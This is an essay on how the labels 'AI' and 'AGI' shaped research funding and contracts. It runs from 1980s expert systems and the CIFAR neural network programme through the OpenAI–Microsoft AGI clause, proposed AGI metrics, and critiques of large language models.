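Michie thought the neglect of learning was harmful because of how people built expert systems. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge as rules, each of which gives a conclusion to draw when certain conditions hold. A rule for diagnosing a car might be that if the engine turns over but will not start, and the fuel gauge reads empty, the tank needs filling. The program compares the facts of a case with its rules' conditions, adds any conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. Developers often got the rules by interviewing a specialist.

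Michie argued that interviews were bound to fail for highly developed skills, because experts lose the ability to describe what they do as it becomes automatic. He recommended rule induction, in which a program works out the rules from a record of the expert's past decisions. He reported that the company Brainware had used it to build a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens, and that all the AI companies he knew to be making money relied on it. Michie was promoting an approach he favoured, and he did not name most of those companies. If he was right, the vocabulary that reassured officials also helped steer public money away from the most profitable way of building expert systems.

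Companies were happy to sell expert systems as AI. In 1984 vendors at the convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence told customers that AI had come of age, and within about two years American AI software companies had raised more than $100 million in venture capital. Public money mattered too, and Haigh describes the 1980s boom as a "government-funded AI bubble" in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column for Communications of the ACM. The British term, intelligent knowledge-based systems, puzzled potential buyers. In a report for managers, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) wrote that no topic in computing was "more confusing to management", but it presented its own eleven case studies, from the United States, Britain and France, as expert systems.

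The bubble burst in the late 1980s. Expert systems proved brittle and expensive to build and maintain, and the special workstations that ran them lost to much cheaper general-purpose computers. An observer who dealt with the vendors recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the business never grew very large and got more attention than it deserved. In *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that investors stopped backing AI startups. Teams inside large companies could no longer count on the AI label to win resources, and some continued their work under other names.

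The same basic idea, automating a complex process with written rules, came back in the 1990s under the name "business logic", and rules were also central to the new field of network security. Wikipedia's *AI winter* quotes Rodney Brooks, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, complaining in 2002 of a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when it was "around you every second of the day".

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, but he thinks the later one was real. AI grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs, and attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak until about 1999. But he found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers.

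### Machine learning outside AI

According to Haigh, neural network researchers had two reasons not to call their work AI in these years. The winter had stigmatised the term, and symbolic researchers dominated the American association, so neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. Their own conference, which began in 1987, was much larger than the association's annual meeting by the 2010s. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

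This is good evidence that researchers kept away from the AI community, but weaker evidence that they were disguising AI research to get grants, because many of them had never used the label. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that researchers in pattern recognition (training machines to sort things such as images into categories) already formed a largely separate community in the 1950s and 1960s. Many worked in engineering schools.

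From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, and used these probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. ARPA classed its own speech research of that decade as AI, but people at IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way. In 2011 IBM's Watson, which the company did call AI, beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by searching millions of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clues.

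The word "informatics" is harder to interpret. In 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its department of artificial intelligence, the best known in Britain, with computer science and cognitive science to form a School of Informatics. The new name dropped "artificial intelligence", but a school covering all three subjects needed a broader title anyway.

Some researchers instead kept the name "AI" but changed the work. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in, whereas most earlier AI programs had treated statements as true or false. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig emphasized probabilistic methods in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which quickly became the standard textbook. Anyone counting grants or courses with "AI" in the title would miss this change, though it probably affected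 researchers' daily work more than most changes of name did.

### The Canadian programme

The best-known programme that supported neural networks without "AI" in its name was Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which connects researchers at different universities, started it in 2004 and gave it about $10 million over ten years. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

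There are reasons to doubt that the name was chosen to hide AI research, although the stigma that Haigh describes would have been a motive. "Neural" was hardly a safe word, since neural networks were still marginal and most leading AI departments had long neglected them. The name also fitted the work. The programme for the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) listed tutorials on training networks with many layers alongside others on biological vision and on binocular rivalry, which occurs when the two eyes see different images. One of the speakers, Yoshua Bengio, called his tutorial "Deep Architectures for Baby AI", so the group was not hiding the term from its students. CIFAR had also used the AI label for a 1983 programme called AI, Robotics & Society, though that was during the boom.

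The group's methods soon succeeded outside universities. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft, where he and two graduate students took only months to match a speech system the company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition to identify objects in photographs, and beat every other entry by a wide margin. Google bought Hinton's startup the next year. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another longtime member of the CIFAR programme, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

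CIFAR presents this as a reward for patience, which is partly fair, because its programme kept scattered researchers in contact while their subject was unfashionable. But AlexNet also depended on cheap graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once, and on a very large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks were also in practical use before the CIFAR programme began. In 1996, a Bell Labs system that LeCun and Bengio helped create was reading handwritten numbers on cheques. CIFAR's money probably sped up the revival and brought more of it to Canada, but it is hard to say whether the revival would have failed without it.

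### DARPA's three waves

After 2012 the incentive to avoid the AI label reversed. CIFAR renamed its programme Learning in Machines & Brains, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* describes it as revolutionising artificial intelligence. CIFAR's history now uses the later name even for the programme's launch in 2004, and calls Hinton, Bengio and LeCun "AI pioneers". *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, drawing on an essay by Stephanie Dick, argues that machine learning researchers did not adopt the term willingly, and that it reached them from outside through funding initiatives and public communication. In Britain, Alvey's planners had avoided the term, but by 2018, as Georghiou notes, the government had made AI one of the four Grand Challenges of its industrial strategy.

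The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), formerly ARPA, divided AI into three waves (DARPA, 2018). The first began in the 1960s and consisted of systems that applied handcrafted rules to narrow tasks. The second began in the 1990s with machine learning systems that found statistical patterns in large amounts of data. DARPA complained that these systems needed a lot of good training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered few performance guarantees and could not explain their results. Third-wave systems would understand context and adapt to new situations. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* adds that they would acquire new knowledge by building models that explain what they encounter.

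The scheme is historically inaccurate, since Rosenblatt's perceptron was learning from examples around 1960 with Navy funding and IBM was building statistical speech recognisers in the 1970s. But it gave DARPA a reason for its spending decisions, because it treated machine learning as real AI with known defects and made fixing them a category the agency could fund.

In September 2018 DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. He said that machines lacked contextual reasoning and that training them to "cover every eventuality" was ultimately impossible. The $2 billion total is a poor guide to how much money the third wave attracted, because DARPA's announcement says that it covered "new and existing programs". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial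 Intelligence*, Walker described an "almost $2 billion" five-year plan that would cover all of the agency's AI investments. That is about $400 million a year, some of which DARPA was already spending.

The campaign's possible work also went well beyond the third wave. DARPA mentioned making machine learning more robust and less wasteful of data, which would improve second-wave systems, and vetting people for security clearances within a week, which is an application. The classification is more likely to have affected new projects. Walker wanted DARPA's AI efforts to centre on contextual reasoning, and the agency had just created a quick route for funding risky AI ideas. Projects could start within three months of an announcement, and researchers then had 18 months to test whether an idea was feasible. Researchers who wanted this money had an obvious reason to describe their proposals as third-wave.

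Walker's diagnosis became outdated in one respect within five years, as large language models, which DARPA's scheme would put in the second wave, were by then handling requests that nobody had specifically prepared them for.

### Which spending counts as AI

In its announcement, DARPA said it had more than 20 programmes advancing the state of the art in AI and more than 60 others "applying AI in some capacity", such as detecting weaknesses in software. Its official total could therefore have been more than 20 or more than 80, depending on which programmes it counted as AI.

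Other federal agencies face the same choice. In February 2019 a presidential executive order told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority, to identify the programmes this covered each year, and to estimate their spending on those programmes. The agencies report through the federal programme that coordinates computing research, which separates spending on AI itself from AI-related spending in other categories, such as robotics. This is better than a single total, but the agencies still have to judge where each project belongs, and their staff have some reason to count generously when the White House has asked for more AI. Reported spending could rise because agencies funded new research or because they reclassified an old project, such as one on image recognition, as AI.

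Georghiou, Michie and Haigh give good reasons to believe that people chose names with funders in mind, but none of them measures how many grants changed their wording while the research stayed the same. Measuring this would require following the same researchers through a period when the label gained or lost value, such as the years around 2012, and comparing the methods and problems in their proposals with the words they used. The papers from each grant would be a better check than abstracts alone, because applicants can describe old work in new terms to get funding.

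## AGI as a laboratory's goal and as a term in a contract

By the early 2000s, most people who still called their work AI were building programs that did one thing well. A few researchers wanted to return to the aim of the Dartmouth proposal, a machine that could do whatever human intelligence does, but the term "AI" no longer conveyed that aim. They settled on the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was at first a slightly embarrassing term for a fringe pursuit. By 2019, the term set the limit of what OpenAI would license to Microsoft, and both companies stood to gain or lose a great deal if anyone declared that AGI had arrived.

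### A name for the old ambition

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that self-copying molecular factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for governments to control. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He did not require them to be conscious or to resemble a brain. He cared whether they could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, because he thought human tiredness and reluctance had limited how fast countries could arm during the Cold War.

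Gubrud's term did not catch on, and others coined it again a few years later. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was *Real AI*, which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that every existing system was "weak", which seemed rude to their builders. Searle had also already given the phrase another meaning in philosophy.

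In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that nobody had given research on general intelligence a name before. Their opening chapter, "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", such as programs for chess or medical diagnosis. They called AGI the original focus of the field and complained that colleagues now treated it like a perpetual motion machine. They thought researchers had wrongly concluded from the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project that trying to build a whole mind was a mistake, when the project's real fault was that it had no theory of mind behind it.

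Pennachin and Goertzel also disputed, on technical grounds, most AI researchers' assumption that solving separate problems would eventually add up to general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a larger system, so excellent narrow programs might not fit together. This is still one of the better reasons for making generality a goal in its own right.

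The two early definitions of AGI differed enough that a system could easily meet Gubrud's and fail Pennachin and Goertzel's. Gubrud's was about the work a machine could take over. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that controlled itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

### The word as a pitch

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Hassabis gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay. According to a profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he started to announce his subject, stalled, and then said the letters "AGI". His hesitation is understandable, given the reputation that Pennachin and Goertzel had described three years earlier.

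The audience at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that might overtake people, was probably receptive to the term AGI. One of the conference's backers, the investor Peter Thiel, became an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Because most of the profession was sceptical, the term would have put off researchers who thought the aim absurd and attracted those who had few other places to pursue it. How much this helped DeepMind recruit is hard to say, because the company also offered good colleagues and, after the purchase, enormous computing power.

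OpenAI, founded as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, gave the term a more formal role. In its Charter of April 2018, it stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition works well enough in a statement of purpose because it is ambitious, concerns what systems can do, and can be applied without settling whether a machine understands anything.

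The definition is much less useful for deciding whether AGI exists. "Most" could mean most jobs, most tasks, or the tasks that earn most of the wages. A system that beat people at all office work but could not lift a box might qualify under only some of these readings. The definition also does not specify whether the humans in question are average workers or the best in each trade, or whether a system counts if it outperforms them at ten times the cost.

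The term AGI most clearly helped OpenAI raise money in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product would have changed its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. This let OpenAI sell the technology it had while promising not to sell AGI, the goal of its mission. The limit of Microsoft's licence therefore depended on a term nobody could define precisely.

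### Who would gain from a declaration

Neither company published the clause, and the accounts of it differ. Willison says it would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, reports that Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. She adds that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, and that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

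On either account, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, because it would keep its most valuable technology and could sell it to anyone. Microsoft stood to lose, because it would be left with ageing models that the ban would make hard to replace. OpenAI had limited how much profit its investors could take, and in 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined its board giving them a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye".

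But the board also had good reasons not to declare AGI. *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how OpenAI had relied exclusively on Microsoft's investment in cloud computing to build its technology, while Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for its assistant, Copilot. A declaration would have started a dispute with the company that supplied OpenAI's computers, and probably a lawsuit over the meaning of "most economically valuable work". OpenAI therefore gained more from being able to use the clause than it would have from using it.

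In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had replaced the vague standard with a profit threshold. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit doesn't measure intelligence, but the definition makes sense as a contract term because it stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI to cut off investors before its technology could pay them in full. A declaration after that point would still have freed OpenAI, but Microsoft would have had much less to lose.

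Because the test concerned the ability to generate profits, the companies could still have disagreed about what a new system would earn. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, whereas The Information described it as a condition for one. If the threshold was only an alternative, the board could have declared AGI while OpenAI was still losing money.

The next version came in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and needed Microsoft's support. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that it had achieved AGI. It did not name the panel's members or publish the standard they would use. The board could no longer settle the question alone, but the panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so Microsoft still could not start the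 process.

The new terms also reduced what depended on the answer. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer leave it without OpenAI's technology. Three other things would still end if the panel agreed that AGI had arrived:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the rule that customers could reach OpenAI's models through a programming interface only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
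- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
- OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, although OpenAI would take longer to pay.

OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A verified declaration of AGI would therefore have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion it earned afterwards. Microsoft would have lost less than that, because it now owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI and so had a claim on roughly $0.5 billion of the saving. Rival cloud companies would also have gained, because they could have started selling access to OpenAI's models.

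Microsoft had one small reason to welcome a declaration of AGI. The agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI set these well above the computing power used to train leading models at the time, so they were unlikely to constrain Microsoft soon.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they dropped the link between AGI and payments. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could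 sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new wording the same way. Under the announced terms, declaring AGI changes no payments and ends no licence. Microsoft gained income that OpenAI could not cut off by declaring AGI, and OpenAI gained a cap on its payments and the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Those two gains were much of what a verified declaration would have given OpenAI.

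The timing suggests that competition between cloud providers was a bigger reason than any change of opinion about machines. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon but took no legal action. OpenAI's stated reasons were flexibility and certainty.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is an unusually clear case of a definition with financial consequences, although nobody ever applied its definition of AGI. The definition must have had its influence through bargaining, because each company knew what the other could lose. It probably helped persuade Microsoft to seek rights to models built after AGI. But we can't conclude that it determined the size of the deals, since two companies this dependent on each other would have renegotiated anyway as OpenAI grew.

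In September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, notes that major questions remain.

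Brockman, OpenAI's president, also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which is fair. Six months earlier, the same remark would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to declare AGI and send the claim to the panel for verification. He could be relaxed about the word because Microsoft no longer stood to lose anything by it.

### Attempts at a measurable definition

Researchers had meanwhile been trying to write testable definitions of AGI. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, instead of setting a single threshold.

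The performance scale compares a system with people. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. Each rank can apply to one narrow task or to a wide range of mental tasks that includes learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman and narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only "emerging".

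The scale makes some disputes easier to handle. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may find that one means "emerging" and the other "expert", and they can then stop arguing about the word. But Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to a future benchmark, and a company that wanted a particular rating would have a stake in which tasks were chosen.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It turns this definition into a list of tests using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models.

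"A Definition of AGI" takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence and weights each at 10 per cent, and a total score of 100 per cent means AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller ones with their own weights. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. The adaptation test resembles a card-sorting task that psychologists use, in which the person must discover an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation.

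| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving an unfamiliar problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long video | 2% | 4% |
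| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, drawing and rotating shapes | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so its 57 per cent does not describe the best systems of late 2026. Its scores on the separate abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 36 points out of 40 on the first four abilities, which are close to what schools teach, and 21 out of 60 on the other six. Giving the first group 80 per cent of the weight would raise the total to 79 per cent without changing any test result. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable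 and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent and still have no long-term memory.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and people can grade systems by hand with the best tests available. This guards against companies training their models on a known set of questions, but two graders can reach different scores. If OpenAI and Microsoft had put this definition in their contract, they would still have needed a panel to decide whether a system met it.

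Hendrycks and colleagues reject the $100 billion test because a narrow product can be hugely profitable, as the iPhone has been. The test could also fail in the other direction, since a very capable system might earn little if competitors sold something similar at cost. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill and specialised job knowledge out of their own definition, so it measures something different from the definition in OpenAI's Charter. A system could score 100 per cent on theirs and still be a mediocre accountant, or outperform most professionals and score lower because it could not retain memories from one day to the next.

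Workarounds are harder to judge. Current systems make up for weak long-term memory by rereading huge amounts of text each time or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because rereading comes to take a lot of computation and breaks down on work that takes weeks. An employer would care only whether the work got done. Ordinary tests of long tasks will show whether the workaround breaks down. If it doesn't, objecting to it looks like the old habit of rejecting a result because of its method.

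The paper also lists dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens, attack power grids or carry out AI research without people. The list is a sensible precaution, because a government that waited for a score of 100 per cent before worrying about these systems could act too late.

### Whether the field should share the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a poor goal for the field however it is defined. They describe six obstacles to choosing good goals, which they call traps, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

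Two problems come from the vagueness of the term "AGI". The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the term and assume they share an aim. "Supercharging bad science" occurs when researchers test claims about something so poorly specified that almost any result can support them. A researcher who sets out to show progress towards AGI, without first stating what would count against it, can interpret most experiments as progress.

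"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. Deciding which abilities belong in a definition of intelligence is such a choice, and so is weighting them equally, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, although they are open about it. "Generality debt" means putting off decisions by appealing to a system's flexibility. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings that researchers have given "general", such as handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data, or accepting problems in ordinary language, and each would lead to a different research programme.

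The remaining traps concern who chooses the goals. In a "goal lottery", a goal is adopted because of luck or incentives rather than merit, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's emphasis on economic value in this category. They use "normalized exclusion" to mean leaving out other disciplines, the communities that AI affects, and researchers who cannot afford the computing power. They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches, and involving a wider group of people in setting goals.

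The history of the Microsoft clause supports part of this argument. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by the work machines do, while its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it by profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call that a stark departure. The public could easily have been under the illusion of consensus about what the word meant, but the two companies clearly were not, since they spent years negotiating over it.

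Most of the problems that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues document existed without AGI, which weakens their case. Researchers chased benchmark scores before the term was fashionable, and the cost of training large models would exclude most universities whatever the companies called their aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give plausible reasons why the word makes these problems worse, but they don't measure how much. Their example of a goal lottery, the long neglect of neural networks, happened when hardly anyone used the term AGI. It is good evidence for spreading money across several approaches, but little evidence about AGI as a goal.

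The strongest reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that a good definition of AGI can avoid the traps they describe, and they accept that *Levels of AGI* goes some way towards this. In that paper, Morris and colleagues separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They modelled their scale on the standards for automated driving, which attach particular risks to particular levels. A shared scale of that kind would help companies and regulators coordinate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such efforts succeeding, and that a single goal is sometimes essential, as with climate change.

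Pennachin and Goertzel's argument about integration strengthens the reply, because if abilities built separately do not combine well, a field with only specific goals could meet all of them and still not have a general system. Large language models are some evidence for this, since training one model on a broad range of text produced abilities that researchers had spent decades pursuing separately. Whether the same approach can lead to AGI is disputed.

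Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that people want a single goal because they want one vision for the field, which conflicts with having many. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" are so glamorous that careful definitions will not stop companies from using them to ask for money and power. The second point is stronger, and Brockman's "AGI era" is a decent example of it. The first seems less serious, because a laboratory can aim at general systems while the rest of the field does other things, provided that funders do not treat the laboratory's aim as everyone's. The underlying disagreement is about how to divide resources, and researchers who want AGI could concede a good deal on that without giving up the goal.

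### Other words for the same aim

Several laboratories have moved away from the term AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI" because AGI had picked up too much science fiction and hype. Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Microsoft calls its own aim "humanist superintelligence." *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the company as newly free to compete directly with OpenAI.

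Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. As a company's goal, it has the advantage that it clearly hasn't been reached, whereas a company that promises AGI has to explain whether its latest model already qualifies. Superintelligence is no easier to measure than AGI, and legislators who want to restrict it have had to write their own definitions.

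OpenAI uses both words. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in November 2026 for laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Competing companies could keep to such an agreement only if they had a common way of telling when one of them had taken a step.

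## Whether language models are intelligent, and where the money has gone

The companies that promise AGI are mostly betting on LLMs. They have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, like the weights of Rosenblatt's perceptron) without changing the basic design. Many researchers expect this bet to fail. Some deny that a program trained to predict text can understand anything, while others think LLMs will stay useful but fall short of human-level intelligence. The critics also disagree about what LLMs lack, and so about which research should be funded instead.

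### Text without meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case that LLMs do not understand language. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that an LLM has no access to the meanings because its training text contains only the forms. Its output makes sense to readers because people interpret language by guessing what a speaker believes and intends, even when there is no speaker. A "stochastic parrot" strings together pieces of language it has seen, according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning".

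Bender and her co-authors also cited experiments with tests of language understanding, on which BERT, an early Google language model, had set records. Other researchers then removed accidental clues from tests of this kind and showed that language models had been relying on them.

Researchers could answer the experimental argument with a better model that passes the altered tests. The argument about form and meaning, which is close to Searle's Chinese room, concerns where meaning comes from, so test scores cannot settle it. The relevant evidence would show that training on sequences of words gives a model more than patterns of words.

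Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two experiments relevant to whether language models are intelligent. In 2022, researchers trained a small relative of OpenAI's GPT models on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The model formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later study, researchers trained models on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the directions almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes.

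The Othello result counts against the view that training on form can yield only form. A defender of Bender's view can reply that the moves fully determine an Othello position, whereas a word does not fully determine the thing it names. The New York result shows that a model can predict very well even when its picture of the world is inaccurate.

Bender and her co-authors wrote mainly to warn about harms:

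- Training has an environmental cost. One training procedure that also searched for the best network design emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models.
- Text from the internet over-represents racist, misogynist and other dominant views. Models repeat and amplify them, which hurts readers and can bias any system that uses a model to sort people or documents.
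- Developers collect more data than anyone can document, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its source.
- People can misuse fluent text, for example to fill an extremist message board with invented supporters.
- Fluency hides errors. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translated his "good morning" on Facebook as "attack them".
- Attackers can extract personal information from the training data, and larger models are more vulnerable to this.

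Few of these harms depend on whether a model understands anything. The carbon emissions and privacy leaks would be the same either way, so the parrot argument is no reason to think the models are harmless.

They also argued that LLMs were misdirecting research. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They thought researchers who used LLMs to beat tests of understanding were taking time away from work on methods that capture meaning, or on smaller, well-documented datasets in more languages. The 26 per cent figure shows how popular BERT was, but not what its users would otherwise have worked on.

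### What other critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer, thinks an intelligent system has to know how the physical world works. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. gentic.news' *LeCun's $1B Bet* quotes him calling the idea of extending LLMs to human level "complete nonsense".

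LeCun's test is whether a system has what researchers call a world model, meaning it can predict the consequences of actions well enough to plan. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts the summary of what comes next. A program that generates video, by contrast, has to predict every pixel, including the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun and his colleagues want to pair JEPA with a second system that acts and learns from the results. A robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before.

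François Chollet, who worked on AI at Google, judges a system by how efficiently it learns new tasks. On this view, a program that solves a problem after training on millions of solved ones has skill, but may not have much intelligence. A writer for the publication Transformer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, whereas the system behind Waymo's driverless taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and still makes strange mistakes. Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to the systems that attempt them.

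Chollet also complained about money and attention. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes him as saying that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI systems to use explicit symbols. A symbolic program can store the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, and apply it correctly to any three people. A neural network that has learned the pattern may still fail on an unusual case. Marcus and like-minded researchers therefore favour neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

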